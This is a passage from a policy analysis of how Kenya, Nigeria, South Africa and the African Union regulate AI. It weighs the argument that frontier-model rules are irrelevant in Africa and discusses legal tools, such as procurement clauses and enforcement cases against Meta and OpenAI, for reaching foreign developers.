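| Hospital | Deployer | The high-risk duties, and disclosure to patients |
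| Patient | User | None that the drafters can have intended |

Under the wording of clause 2, the technology company is more likely the provider and the hospital the deployer, though Latif treats the company as the deployer. Either way, most of the burden falls on the two Kenyan organisations, as Latif argues.

Kenya's bill would require technology companies that build on foreign models to keep records of the training datasets for five years, which would be almost impossible because only the foreign developer knows what those datasets contain. Ngugi raises the same problem for Kenyan developers who adapt open-source models. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to the companies that build on them. Kenya's bill has no such rule, so a technology company would have to give its regulator documents that it had no right to demand from the developer. At best, it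 could file the public summary of training data that EU law requires the developer to publish. Even if the records were complete, the regulator would have no standard to judge them by, because the bill does not require the data to be accurate or representative, as Latif points out.

The patient's position is also weaker than the word "liable" suggests, because the bill relies on criminal offences and administrative orders and, as Latif notes, gives injured people no right to damages. If the hospital had carried out every assessment properly, the wrong diagnosis might not be an offence, and the patient would have to sue under ordinary law.

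Latif also argues that the bill assumes a provider with some presence in Kenya. The text supports this only in part, since the definition of a provider doesn't mention Kenya. OpenAI develops ChatGPT and offers it to Kenyans under its own name, so it would be hard to deny that it places that system on the Kenyan market. As a provider, it would have to explain the chatbot's purpose and limits to users, which it could probably do with documents California already requires it to publish. It might also have to assess the effect on Kenyan jobs. Latif's claim that a foreign developer has no obligation whatsoever is too strong for a company's own chatbot. The claim is more persuasive for the hospital, where the developer supplies one component of someone else's product and can say that it markets a model rather than a system.

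Whether the bill applies outside Kenya also depends on clause 3, which might limit it to activity in the country. Oraro's clause-by-clause commentary skips that clause. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Bill, including AI authority governance was introduced to Senate* describes the bill as applying to "providers, deployers, and users". Courts in common-law countries such as Kenya usually presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless it says so, which favours Latif's reading. But a company that sells a service to someone in Nairobi is arguably acting in Kenya.

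Latif's case is strongest on enforcement. The Commissioner's main powers, such as entering premises and summoning witnesses, work only on people and companies that Kenyan authorities can reach. The EU and South Korea in some circumstances require foreign providers to appoint a local representative, but the bill does not. Ngugi concludes that no Kenyan official can compel foreign developers to open their systems for an audit. That is probably true under this bill, but it need not be true under every Kenyan law. Latif notes that in 2020 Kenya introduced a tax on the local revenue of foreign digital companies with no physical presence there.

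The bill would have left foreign developers mostly alone, mainly because it had no way to make them comply. This also made the bill harder on Kenyan companies, which would have had to answer for models they did not make and could not inspect.

### Why the Senate committee rejected it

In October 2026 the Senate's Standing Committee on Information, Communication and Technology rejected the bill. In *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, Ngugi (2026) reports that the committee found the penalties too harsh and the rules too burdensome for a sector that is still developing. It thought that large fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance work would drive local developers out of the market. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee also rejected the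 bill because it thought legislation should wait for a national AI policy.

The committee recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill. That recommendation does not defeat the bill, but in practice a bill has poor prospects once the responsible committee has advised against it. Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on a Kenyan site that tracks legislation, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded vote.

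The committee's reported reasons concern the burden on Kenyan companies. They don't include scarce compute, the absence of frontier developers in Kenya, or doubts about whether the bill would bind anyone, though the committee's full report may contain arguments that the press left out. A bill that placed more of the duties on foreign developers, and fewer on the start-ups that use their models, would have partly addressed the concern about burden.

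Data protection specialist Risper Onyango came closer to the irrelevance argument in a radio discussion of the bill in March. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* reports Onyango's remark that Kenya has not yet developed advanced, or "strong", AI, which is a version of step 2. But Onyango used it to support different rules for different sectors and more help for innovation, and did not claim that foreign models were irrelevant to Kenya.

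Nyamu, in the same report, rejected the idea that only producers of AI need to regulate it: "We can't be consumers of AI without regulating it." A consumer country has to make some rules for foreign producers if it wants to influence the products it buys. Nyamu's bill, however, mostly regulated the Kenyan companies that operate between those producers and Kenyan consumers.

Without the bill, Kenya still has its Data Protection Act of 2019, which covers some automated decisions, and its cybercrime law. Neither law was written with frontier model developers in mind. Ngugi (2026), in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*, described tighter cybercrime rules in July as the second part of the government's approach, alongside a dedicated AI bill. The national policy that the committee wants first could still address those developers.

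### The African Union, Nigeria and South Africa

The African Union's Executive Council endorsed the Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024. Like the argument that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant in Africa, the strategy starts from the continent's shortage of compute, but it treats the lack of data centres and computing platforms as a problem for member states to solve, along with shortages of data and skills. Its other aims are to gain the benefits of AI, attract investment, cooperate across borders and reduce risks. Its work on risks covers ethics, human rights and technical standards for safety and security.

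The African Union's AI strategy sets no compute threshold and places no duties on developers of advanced models. It could not have imposed binding duties, because the Union regulates companies mainly through treaties that its members must ratify. Its convention on cybersecurity and personal data, adopted in 2014, did not have enough ratifications to enter into force until 2023. An African treaty on frontier models could easily take as long, and the models would be very different by then.

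Nigeria has gone further towards binding rules. Its National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill, still a proposal in early 2026, would give regulators explicit authority over high-risk AI systems, according to TechTrends' *Nigeria steps into AI regulation*. Companies would have to do annual impact assessments, and the authorities could suspend a system that broke the rules. These powers apply to systems already in use, unlike a licence that developers would need before releasing a model. TechTrends says the bill focuses on finance, public administration, biometrics and automated decisions, which again sorts AI by use rather than by capability.

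The fines, which are more relevant to frontier regulation, are capped at 10 million naira or 2% of a company's revenue in Nigeria. If the higher figure applies, the percentage sets the cap once local revenue passes 500 million naira. The drafters probably had foreign firms in mind, though not necessarily AI developers, because a fine based on "locally derived" revenue makes most sense for companies that also earn money elsewhere.

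The maximum fine would still be modest for a frontier developer. If one company had all of Nigeria's roughly 13 million AI users as customers, and 1% of them paid $5 a month, it would earn about $7.8 million a year there and face a maximum fine of about $156,000. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

TechTrends argues that Nigeria has more bargaining power than most African countries because companies would not want to leave a market of over 220 million people. This is plausible for banks, telephone companies and social networks with large Nigerian businesses, but less clear for an AI developer whose Nigerian customers mostly use the free version of its product, since leaving would cost it little revenue. The power to suspend a system may matter more than the fine, because Nigerian banks and ministries would have to stop using the system even if its developer ignored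 the regulator.

South Africa published a draft national AI policy for public comment in April 2026. It proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulatory authority, along with tax breaks and grants to encourage investment. Such a policy guides later laws but does not itself bind companies. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft the same month, after journalists found that its reference list included works that do not exist. He thought the most likely explanation was that an AI tool had generated the references and nobody had checked them.

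The withdrawal was unrelated to the policy's treatment of foreign developers, so it is not evidence for or against the view that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant in Africa. It delayed rules in the African country with the most data centres and the highest measured use of AI. The withdrawal resulted from a failure of human oversight by an organisation that used AI, which a duty on the tool's developer would probably not have prevented.

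### Four explanations for the silence

The Kenyan bill's definition of a provider could include OpenAI, and its design duty applies to anyone who designs an AI system, but the bill provides no way to enforce these provisions abroad. This looks more like an oversight than a decision to leave out frontier developers. If lawmakers had considered those developers irrelevant, they would probably have written the bill differently, for example by limiting the definition to companies established in Kenya or explaining that the makers of foreign models were outside its scope.

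Many commentators overlooked the gap too. Oraro commented in enough detail to object to the wording of a confidentiality clause, but did not mention general-purpose models and described the definition of a provider as in line with international practice. EY's summary for investors does not cover the subject either. Latif did notice the gap and proposed changes that would place direct duties on foreign developers.

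Limited capacity explains weak enforcement better than it explains silence about model developers. Latif considers the Commissioner's funding, which would come from parliamentary allocations and donations, entirely inadequate for the work. TechTrends expects African regulators to struggle to hire technical experts, because private companies pay more, and to act mainly on incidents that attract public attention. But a clause requiring foreign developers to submit their existing test results would be easy to write and take little work to administer. Elsewhere, the drafters were willing to give the Commissioner a heavy workload, including audits, a public register, complaints, a testing programme and AI education in every county. An official short of staff might also prefer questioning a few large developers to inspecting hundreds of hospitals and lenders.

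Borrowing from the EU's AI Act explains the bill's structure well. The four risk classes and the definitions follow the Act closely. NTV Kenya describes the bill as mirroring the Act, and The Standard lists alignment with it among the Commissioner's tasks. The similarity makes the bill's omission of rules for general-purpose models harder to explain, because the Act has a whole chapter on them.

The drafters of Kenya's bill may have worked partly from an older version of the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, and it used the word "user" for the organisation that the final Act calls a deployer. Kenya's bill uses both words. Clause 28 requires the "user" of a system to protect people affected by automated decisions, which makes sense if "user" has its 2021 meaning. But the bill defines a user as anyone who interacts with a system or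 is affected by it, so the clause, read literally, would require even a patient affected by a decision to provide these protections. The drafters can't have relied only on the 2021 proposal, because "deployer" entered the European text in 2023, when the European Parliament also added rules for foundation models. They probably had a version with model rules and did not copy them.

Other priorities seem the most likely reason. The Senate's digest of the bill lists four concerns behind it: the originality of academic and creative work, lost jobs, redundant professional skills and children's use of AI. According to Ngugi, Nyamu also cited AI-generated images used to harass female politicians, and Kenya has a general election in 2027. The bill matches these concerns closely, with criminal penalties for deepfakes and a duty to assess job losses.

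These explanations can overlap. A senator worried about deepfakes could take the relevant parts of a European law and leave out a chapter that seemed to concern other countries, without checking whether it did. The irrelevance argument could then influence a bill without anyone stating or consciously accepting it. The Kenyan record neither proves this nor rules it out, but it contains much more direct evidence of concern about deepfakes and jobs than of any view about who trains frontier models.

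| Text | General-purpose or frontier models | Compute threshold | Reach over foreign developers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 | No category; defines only generative AI | None | The definition of a provider could include them, but with no practical means of enforcement | Committee recommended in 2026 that the Senate not proceed |
| African Union, Continental AI Strategy | No duties on their developers | None | None, because it is not binding | Endorsed in July 2024 |
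| Nigeria, National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill | None reported | None reported | Probably intended, since fines can depend on Nigerian revenue | Still a bill in early 2026 |
| South Africa, draft national AI policy | None reported | None reported | None directly, because a policy does not bind companies | Withdrawn in April 2026 |

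## The case for leaving frontier rules to other countries

An African regulator could accept that a law can bind a foreign developer and still decide not to write one. It might have better uses for its staff, or expect other governments to do the work. This version of the irrelevance argument is about priorities and doesn't depend on step 4, the claim that frontier rules would bind nobody in Africa.

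### Waiting until there is an industry to regulate

In *Why Hasty AI Regulation Could Hurt Africa*, Gitau and Kitonga (2024) argue that governments should remove the bottlenecks holding back AI in Africa before regulating it, or "there will be no ecosystem to regulate." Shikoh Gitau runs Qhala, a digital innovation company, and Kavengi Kitonga is a researcher at the organisation whose 2024 study called AI regulation premature in Africa. They say regulation works only where a functioning AI sector exists, which most African countries still lack. Few universities there teach machine learning, for example, and nobody knows whether products built on so little local data can make a profit. In their view, strict rules would draw attention away from these problems and stifle start-ups.

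Advocates of waiting cite M-PESA, the mobile money service that Kenya's Safaricom launched in 2007. It grew for years under existing rules before the government wrote specific ones for mobile money. But Safaricom is a Kenyan company with offices in Nairobi, so officials could watch the service and step in. They can't do the same with a developer in California, which makes waiting riskier.

Waiting is also unnecessary for protecting African AI developers, as Gitau and Kitonga want to do, because a duty that began at 10²⁵ FLOP would not affect any of them. Nigeria alone already has about 13 million users of generative AI, even if Africa's AI industry may be young. Gitau and Kitonga consider existing privacy and data protection law a sufficient safeguard for now, but those laws govern what companies do with personal information and don't require anyone to test whether a model can help with a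 cyberattack.

Other advocates of patience would regulate foreign developers such as OpenAI sooner and more strictly than local ones. In *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, Nyongesa (2026) advises Kenya to "build first, regulate smartly" and would spare start-ups with turnover below 100 million shillings (about $770,000) from full audits. Nyongesa also wants foreign providers to assess the local impact of systems trained on Kenyan data before deploying them.

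Sharon Nzuki of Ernst & Young comes closer to making compute a condition of regulation. In an October 2026 column in Business Daily, Nzuki proposes that Kenya start with transparency, labelling and guidance, and add punitive enforcement for high-risk systems once it has the necessary "data, compute, assurance, procurement and regulatory machinery". This order makes sense for rules that require Kenyan companies to audit their systems. It is less persuasive for frontier rules, because an official doesn't need GPUs to read a developer's test results or ask why some are missing.

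The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends having safeguards in place from the outset, because harm from AI can spread quickly once many people use a system. The benefits arrive more slowly because they depend on skills, infrastructure and institutions. This argument supports caution, but it relies partly on theoretical work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman and does not measure harm in Africa.

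In March 2026 the OECD helped to organise a workshop in Nairobi for officials from 12 African countries. Drawing on that workshop, the OECD's *AI governance in Africa* calls the choice between regulation and innovation a "false dichotomy". That goes too far, since a start-up that pays for an audit has less money for engineers, although predictable rules can make investors more willing to back a product. The case for waiting is still a good argument for going easy on small African companies, but it has little bearing on frontier developers.

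### What the World Bank means by "small AI"

In October 2026 the World Bank published advice that readers could easily mistake for support of the view that frontier AI regulation is irrelevant in Africa. Whitehead (2026) reported it under the headline *World Bank Tells Sub-Saharan Africa to Build Small AI, Not Frontier Systems*, which a busy official might read as permission to ignore frontier models.

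The World Bank's advice in *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* concerns what to build. The Bank expects most developing countries to gain more from adapting existing systems to local languages and needs than from building expensive frontier models, partly because computing power is scarce. By its figures, only 5% of the data centres in sub-Saharan Africa are ready for AI work, and some 900 million people in the region are offline. It uses "small AI" for smaller, task-specific tools that can help farmers, teachers and health workers even where bandwidth and computing power are limited.

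The same article treats regulation as a separate task and tells governments to set clear rules that encourage innovation while managing risk. In the World Bank's *Regional Economic Updates* (2026), the summary of the Bank's Africa report recommends practical AI together with stronger "institutions and governance". Global Issues' *Africa Can Grow Faster With AI—If It Moves Now* (2026) says African countries do not need to develop the most powerful models, but it asks their governments for practical rules on consumer protection and cybersecurity and warns about dependence on foreign providers.

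Following the World Bank's advice could even make frontier rules more important to Africa. A tool that uses generative AI typically adapts an existing large model, and the World Bank notes in its main report that fine-tuning can undo the protections built into that model. Successive versions of a model can respond differently to the same prompt, so an update in California could change what a small crop-advice tool tells farmers. Other small AI does not depend on frontier models. For instance, a program that recognises cassava disease in photographs may run on a specialised model that no frontier developer helped build.

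### Too few regulators

A shortage of staff and money is a harder objection to answer. In a survey cited by the World Bank, 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were sufficient, compared with 15% in high-income countries. For governments with little regulatory capacity, the World Bank recommends using existing laws first and finding out where they fall short. The OECD agrees that enforcing those laws better may achieve more than creating new institutions.

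Existing laws can do a good deal. In 2023 Senegal's data protection commission rejected a company's application to monitor its employees with facial recognition. That same year, Kenya's data protection commissioner suspended Worldcoin, which scanned people's irises to give them a digital identity. In both cases, officials used a general law against an organisation operating in their own country, and the people they protected were easy to identify.

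A team that tested frontier models would be a much less certain investment. It would need scarce engineers, and it might mostly repeat tests that developers and foreign agencies had already done. Rich countries are short of expertise too. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found that UK regulators in several sectors lacked AI knowledge and skills.

These are good reasons for an African regulator to spend most of its time on local uses of AI, but not to ignore the models underneath, because some work on frontier models takes little time. California already makes developers publish transparency reports, which one official could read in a few days. The same model may also support hundreds of local products, so finding a defect in it once could save inspectors from finding it separately in each hospital and bank. The World Bank makes the related point that governance is most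 effective when it influences developers' early choices, such as acceptable error rates, before they become hard to reverse.

An office with twenty investigators might reasonably assign nineteen to employers, lenders and ministries, and one to the few models that most of those organisations use. A more ambitious project, such as a testing laboratory, would probably have to wait or be run jointly by several countries.

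### Delayed releases and withdrawal

A developer that dislikes a country's rules can release its products there late or leave altogether. Meta said it might leave Nigeria after losing a case there in 2025. The World Bank worries that such pressure could push developing countries into a "race to the bottom" where they remove essential safeguards to attract foreign investment.

Technology companies already treat regions differently. Google opened its chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini, to more than 180 countries in May 2023 but did not offer it in the EU until July. In 2024, after complaining that European regulation was unpredictable, Meta did not license the versions of Llama 3.2 that can interpret images to companies based in the EU. Both cases had more to do with data protection than with frontier rules, but they show that even a rich market of about 450 million people can face delays.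 A government in Accra or Nairobi has far less to offer these companies and should take the risk seriously.

How much risk a rule carries depends on what it costs the developer. Suppose one company served all 3 million or so of Kenya's AI users, and 1% of them paid $5 a month:

3,000,000 × 0.01 × $5 × 12 = $1.8 million a year

Ten compliance staff at $200,000 each would cost more than that, so a Kenyan rule that required a dedicated team could persuade the developer to leave. But if Kenya only asked for a copy of a safety report that the developer had already written for California, the developer could comply by sending an email. The threat of withdrawal is therefore a strong argument against expensive rules that only one small country imposes, but a weak one against cheap rules, and weaker still if several countries ask for the same thing.

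Developers do not always leave when a country that imports AI gets strict. In January 2026 the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, under a 2012 cybercrime law. Officials objected to its association with nonconsensual sexually explicit content. They lifted the ban five days later, after xAI strengthened its safeguards. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because other governments were objecting to Grok at the same time and xAI may have acted mainly in response to them.

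Withdrawal also has less effect on open-weight models, because copies that people have already downloaded keep working.

### Which foreign protections reach Lagos

The remaining argument is that the EU and California already regulate the models Africans use, so Africans get much of the protection without rules of their own. The World Bank describes how this could happen, in a process scholars call the de facto Brussels effect. A company that finds it expensive to follow different rules in different markets may apply the strictest ones everywhere, so that European law changes what people buy in countries where it has no legal force.

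The effect of foreign rules depends on how cheaply a company can separate its markets. Training a separate frontier model for each region costs too much, so a change to a model's parameters usually reaches all its customers. Filters, age checks and complaint channels are much easier to vary by country. A person in Lagos would therefore get only some of the benefits of foreign rules.

| Duty under foreign rules | What reaches someone in Lagos | What stops at the regulator's border |
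|---|---|---|
| Model testing | Dangerous abilities found and reduced before release | The choice of which harms and languages to test |
| Weight security | Nearly all of the protection | The power to inspect the developer's defences |
| Documentation | Whatever the developer publishes | Confidential files, and any right to demand more |
| Incident reporting | Repairs to the shared model | The report itself, unless a foreign regulator passes it on |
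| Remedies for users | Almost nothing | Orders, fines and an official who handles complaints |

Weight security is the clearest benefit of other countries' frontier rules. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use them against victims anywhere, so securing a server in Virginia protects Nigerians as well as Americans. Separate Nigerian security rules would add little. Security rules don't help with open-weight models, because their developers have already released the weights.

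The benefits of testing also extend to other countries if the developer sells the same model in a place with testing rules. If European requirements lead a developer to make its model less useful for designing a biological weapon, the model will also be less useful for that in Lagos. But a developer that avoided Europe and the American states with such laws could offer an untested model in Nigeria. A small or distilled model might also fall below the thresholds at which foreign rules apply.

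Foreign testers may also miss local problems. The World Bank advises validating a language model with inputs as close as possible to real conditions of use. A safeguard that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English might fail in Hausa or Yoruba, and a European official has little reason to check. Yilma and Mutung'u, in *AI regulation in Africa*, argue that African countries should base their rules on African realities and move past European parameters. They are criticizing African laws that copy Europe's, but a government that relied only on European tests would have the same problem.

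Anyone in Lagos can read what the EU and California make developers publish. A Nigerian start-up may also receive the same technical information as a French one, because it is easier for a developer to send every customer the same file. But if the developer sends the start-up less, no Nigerian authority has a clear power to demand the rest. Nigerian officials also cannot use the confidential information that the European Commission collects unless the Commission shares it.

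Relying on other countries' rules works badly for incident reports. If a developer finds and repairs a serious fault in a model used worldwide, the repair protects Nigerians along with everyone else. But the notice goes to officials in Brussels or Sacramento, and a bank in Lagos may need the warning just as urgently. When OpenAI found accounts using ChatGPT to influence Ghana's 2024 election, it banned them before the vote but published its findings about two months after it. California's requirement to report critical safety incidents would probably not have helped, because it covers much graver events than fake comments. A Ghanaian reporting rule could have covered election interference and set a deadline that suited Ghana's needs.

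Foreign frontier rules do least for people who want a remedy. The rules mostly give powers to officials rather than compensation to individuals, so even a user in Paris gets little money from them. But the Parisian has a regulator with power over the developer, while a victim in Lagos gets nothing from a fine paid in Brussels and would have to rely on Nigerian law.

Nigeria might struggle to enforce its laws against a foreign company, as even Italy has. Italy's data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, €20 million for unlawfully processing the data of people in Italy. The World Bank reports that the fine remains unenforced and that the company has yet to delete the data. A domestic rule can therefore fail too, though a country without one can't begin a case.

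Relying on other countries is therefore a good policy for securing model weights and a reasonable one for most testing. But it leaves African governments poorly informed about incidents and gives their citizens almost no means of redress.

### When foreign rules change

Even the protections that reach Lagos depend on politicians elsewhere. The EU's recent amendment put off most duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into products. The World Bank attributes many of the changes to worries about competitiveness, pressure from industry and delays in writing technical standards. More than 40 civil society organisations objected that the changes weakened fundamental rights and that the public had too little say.

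The delay suggests that European lawmakers will revise the Act under pressure, but it left the EU's duties for frontier models in place, so it does not show that Africans have already lost protection from frontier risks. The American state laws look less secure because of federal opposition. If Congress or a court overrode California's law, developers could stop publishing the reports that an African regulator had come to rely on.

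African governments have little say in frontier AI rules. According to a United Nations count that the World Bank reproduces, 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had taken no part in any of seven AI governance initiatives outside the UN system. Brookings' *Why Africa should sequence, not rush into AI* favours introducing AI gradually, but it warns of a cycle of dependency in which other countries design both the models and the systems that govern them.

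An African country's own rules could also weaken under pressure from industry, perhaps faster than Europe's, but its government would at least take part in the decision to weaken them. If it relied entirely on the disclosures California requires from developers, and California stopped requiring them, it would have to ask the developers for the same information without the legal power to demand it.

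## What a country without frontier computing power can require of foreign developers

A government that wants to demand information from a Californian developer with no local office first needs a legal ground for regulating it. Latif finds one in effects-based jurisdiction, the principle that a country may regulate conduct abroad to the extent that the conduct has effects at home. Competition, data protection and tax law already use this principle, and Kenya relied on it for its 2020 tax on foreign digital services. Latif would extend it to foreign providers whose systems Kenyan organisations use for high-risk work. These providers would have to register with the Commissioner, supply technical documentation and submit to conformity assessments, formal checks that a system meets legal requirements.

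Latif concedes that Kenya alone lacks the market power that makes companies obey the EU. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report a similar worry about poorer countries that copy European rules without the capacity to enforce them. The proposed duties also differ greatly in how much work they require. Registering means filling in a form, but a conformity assessment of a frontier model could occupy specialists at both the developer and the regulator for months. A country in Kenya's position would do better to start with duties that a developer can meet using work it has already done.

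### Six legal instruments

None of the following instruments requires the regulator to own a GPU.

| Instrument | What triggers it | What the developer must do | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local representative | Offering a covered model in the country | Appoint someone there to receive official letters and answer questions | A register and a few days' work a year |
| Recognition of foreign filings | Offering a model for which a safety document already exists abroad | Send a copy | A few weeks' reading a year |
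| Incident notice | A serious incident that affects local users, or that the developer reports abroad | Notify the regulator within a fixed time | One official on call |
| Procurement clause | A public body buying an AI product | Meet the contract's terms on testing, updates and records | A model contract, then checks on delivery |
| Deployer duty | A local bank or hospital using a model for high-risk work | Give the deployer the documents it needs, or risk losing the customer | Inspections of local organisations |
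| Existing data protection, consumer and competition law | Use of personal data, misleading conduct or abuse of market power | Comply with the general law | Investigations that can last years |

A country can require foreign developers to appoint a local representative, so that an official in Nairobi, for example, has someone to contact. South Korea requires this only of large foreign companies. The requirement fails if the representative is a law firm that merely receives mail and has no authority, because a fine on that firm would not take money from the developer. A legislature could make the representative liable for the developer's breaches, but few firms would then take the job for a low fee.

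A country can recognise foreign filings by accepting a document such as a Californian transparency report as compliance with its own law. Even if the European Commission has to keep a developer's file secret, the developer can normally send its own copy. Since foreign reports may not cover local languages and foreign laws may change, the local law should list the information it requires and treat a foreign report as one way of providing it.

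An African regulator can't search a developer's logs, so it relies on developers to report incidents honestly, but it can compare their notices with incidents that journalists and foreign authorities make public. The definition of an incident should include election interference and large-scale fraud as well as the more serious events covered by California's law. It should also set a minimum size, so that developers don't overwhelm the regulator with reports of single phishing emails.

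Procurement clauses are the easiest to enforce because a ministry can stop paying without suing anyone abroad. Sidney lists procurement volume among the few kinds of leverage that vendors cannot ignore, and recommends that African governments write shared requirements. A contract could demand test results in local languages and notice before the supplier switches to a new model version. But it covers only what the state buys, so it would not apply to a free chatbot that a civil servant uses to draft letters.

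A legal duty on deployers reaches the developer through a chain of contracts. If the law requires a hospital to hold certain documents, the hospital asks its technology supplier for them, and the supplier asks the developer. A large bank may get the documents because it can take its business elsewhere. A start-up that has accepted a developer's standard terms probably won't. The Kenyan bill's rule on training records had this problem. A better law would let the start-up comply by asking for the documents and reporting any refusal. The regulator would then know which developers refuse and could bar their models from high-risk uses.

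Segun and colleagues count data protection laws in 36 of Africa's 54 countries. A regulator could already use these laws against a chatbot company that mishandles users' conversations, but not to require safety tests.

Latif also proposes a right to damages for people harmed by systems that break the rules. In high-risk cases, the burden of proof would move to the provider or deployer. This would cost the regulator almost nothing, because injured people would bring the cases themselves. A patient in Nairobi would no longer have to prove what went wrong inside a model that nobody in Kenya can inspect. But the hospital can't inspect the model either, so it might have to pay because it couldn't show that the model worked properly. The law would need to let the hospital recover its losses from the developer. Latif cites as precedents the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the European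 Commission withdrew in 2025, and the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software.

Latif's remaining proposals would strengthen Kenya's own institutions. They include a binding procedure for coordinating regulators, seats for financial regulators on the advisory committee, disclosure of energy and water use by AI infrastructure, and funding set as a percentage of the technology sector's revenue. Public bodies would also have to publish a register of the AI systems they use. The register may be the most useful of these for frontier models, because a government can't put conditions on foreign models it doesn't know it relies on.

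### Nigeria's penalties against Meta

Nigeria has tested how far a large foreign technology company will obey an African regulator. Three of its agencies imposed penalties totalling nearly $290 million on Meta, according to Nairametrics' *FCCPC reacts to Meta’s threat of exiting Nigeria over $220 million fine* (2025).

The largest penalty came from Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC), which began investigating WhatsApp's new privacy policy in May 2021. In April 2024 Meta offered changes that the commission considered inadequate, according to ARTICLE 19's *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024). That July the FCCPC imposed a $220 million penalty and ordered Meta to change its practices. Its findings included unauthorised transfers of Nigerians' data, discriminatory treatment and the tying of one service to another, according to Templars' *Client Alert ARCON Suit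 and FCCPC Order* (2024). A tribunal upheld the penalty on 25 April 2025 and added $35,000 in costs, but it struck out one of the commission's orders because it had no legal basis, according to a statement from the FCCPC (2025). Meta and WhatsApp had 60 days to pay, according to Onyekachi's *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 Million fine* (2025).

Meta threatened in court filings to suspend its platforms in Nigeria. ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria’s users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a joint statement with African digital rights groups, urged the authorities to stand firm but warned that a withdrawal would cut off millions of people. That prospect gives such a threat its force. Meta did not leave, but it does not seem to have paid the fine in full, because in September 2026 it was negotiating a settlement with the FCCPC after losing its first appeal, according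 to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission (NDPC) settled much sooner, on terms that favoured Meta. In February 2025 it had demanded $32.8 million after investigating how the company handled the data of more than 60 million Nigerians. It had also ordered Meta to obtain explicit consent for targeted advertising and to stop sending data abroad without approval. Meta sued, and they settled on 30 October 2025. The newspaper Premium Times later obtained certified copies of the settlement and published the terms in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (carried by allAfrica, 2026). The NDPC set aside all its orders. In return, Meta promised its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards, and agreed to follow a law that already applied to it and to pay the commission's lawyers.

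The NDPC denies that it wrote off the whole sum. It says that Meta paid part of it and that joint projects replaced the rest, TheNigeriaLawyer reports, but it has not disclosed how much Meta paid. Without a figure, its account is hard to accept, and the Nigerian lawyer Olumide Babalola, who obtained a certified copy from the court, also concluded that the settlement effectively nullified the fine. The joint projects do exist, as the commission launched a Meta-supported programme of training and public awareness in June 2026, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026).

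The rest of the $290 million was probably a 60 billion naira penalty (about $37 million) that Nigeria's advertising regulator imposed on Meta's local subsidiary. A court struck it down on 18 June 2026 because the regulator had exceeded its powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON’s N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*.

Private users did better than the NDPC on one point. *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Lagos judge ruled that Meta could not rely on its contract with users as the legal basis for profiling them, and gave the company eight weeks to comply. The ruling covered much the same practice as the consent order that the NDPC had given up, and it supports Latif's case for letting injured people sue.

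The Nigerian cases apply only partly to AI models. They show that a foreign company will hire lawyers, attend hearings and negotiate instead of ignoring an African regulator. But Meta has a Nigerian subsidiary and a large advertising business to protect, so it had more to lose by leaving than an AI developer with mostly free users would. On the other hand, Meta was resisting a large penalty and orders that affected how it makes money, whereas a simple filing rule would give a developer little reason to resist.

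The advertising regulator lost after stretching an old law, and an agency that used a consumer statute to demand tests for cyberattack abilities could lose in the same way. A short new statute would be safer. Nigeria is nevertheless extending its existing laws to AI. In July 2026 President Bola Tinubu told the FCCPC to investigate AI platforms along with Meta, Google and X, after news organisations complained about unauthorised use of their work, according to allAfrica's *Tinubu Directs FCCPC to Investigate Meta, Google, X, AI Platforms* (2026).

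### South Africa's remedies for OpenAI

South Africa's Competition Commission has already placed duties on a frontier developer. Its inquiry into digital platforms and news media covered generative AI and foreign companies with an economic effect in South Africa, according to the commission's *Publication of the Final Report and Decision* (2025). The inquiry evidently began on 17 October 2023, although the notice gives the year as 2025, because the notice also lists public hearings in March 2024. In provisional findings of February 2025, the commission noted that AI developers had benefited from South African news content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Commission closed inquiry into media and digital platforms market*.

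The Competition Commission published its final report on 13 November 2025. According to Accounting Academy's *Competition Commission final Media and Digital Platforms Market Inquiry (MDPMI) report*, it set enforceable remedies for OpenAI, Meta, TikTok, Microsoft and X, and established a funding package negotiated with Google. Bizcommunity's *MDPMI report released with remedies* puts the support for the media at R688 million, or about $40 million. Daily Maverick reports that the companies agreed to the remedies in all but one case.

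*A Pragmatic Win, Not a Structural Fix* (Markovitz, 2025) describes a mostly pre-negotiated settlement that shows the limits of a regulator in the global south. In a second commentary, in *Media and Digital Platforms Inquiry final report*, Markovitz defends the settlement because most remedies, including controls on AI, took effect at once. A court fight could have lasted years. The comparison with Nigeria supports this view, although South Africa asked for less money and probably for less painful changes.

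The inquiry is the best evidence that an African authority does not need frontier chips to bind a company like OpenAI. It covered the market for news, so it does not show that OpenAI would accept an African safety rule as readily. South African law on foreign conduct is also unsettled. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* describes a Constitutional Court case on how far the competition authorities can pursue coordination abroad that causes harm in South Africa.

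### What it costs to test a model

A regulator that wants to check a developer's documents has to run some tests of its own. The costs below are rough estimates based on stated assumptions.

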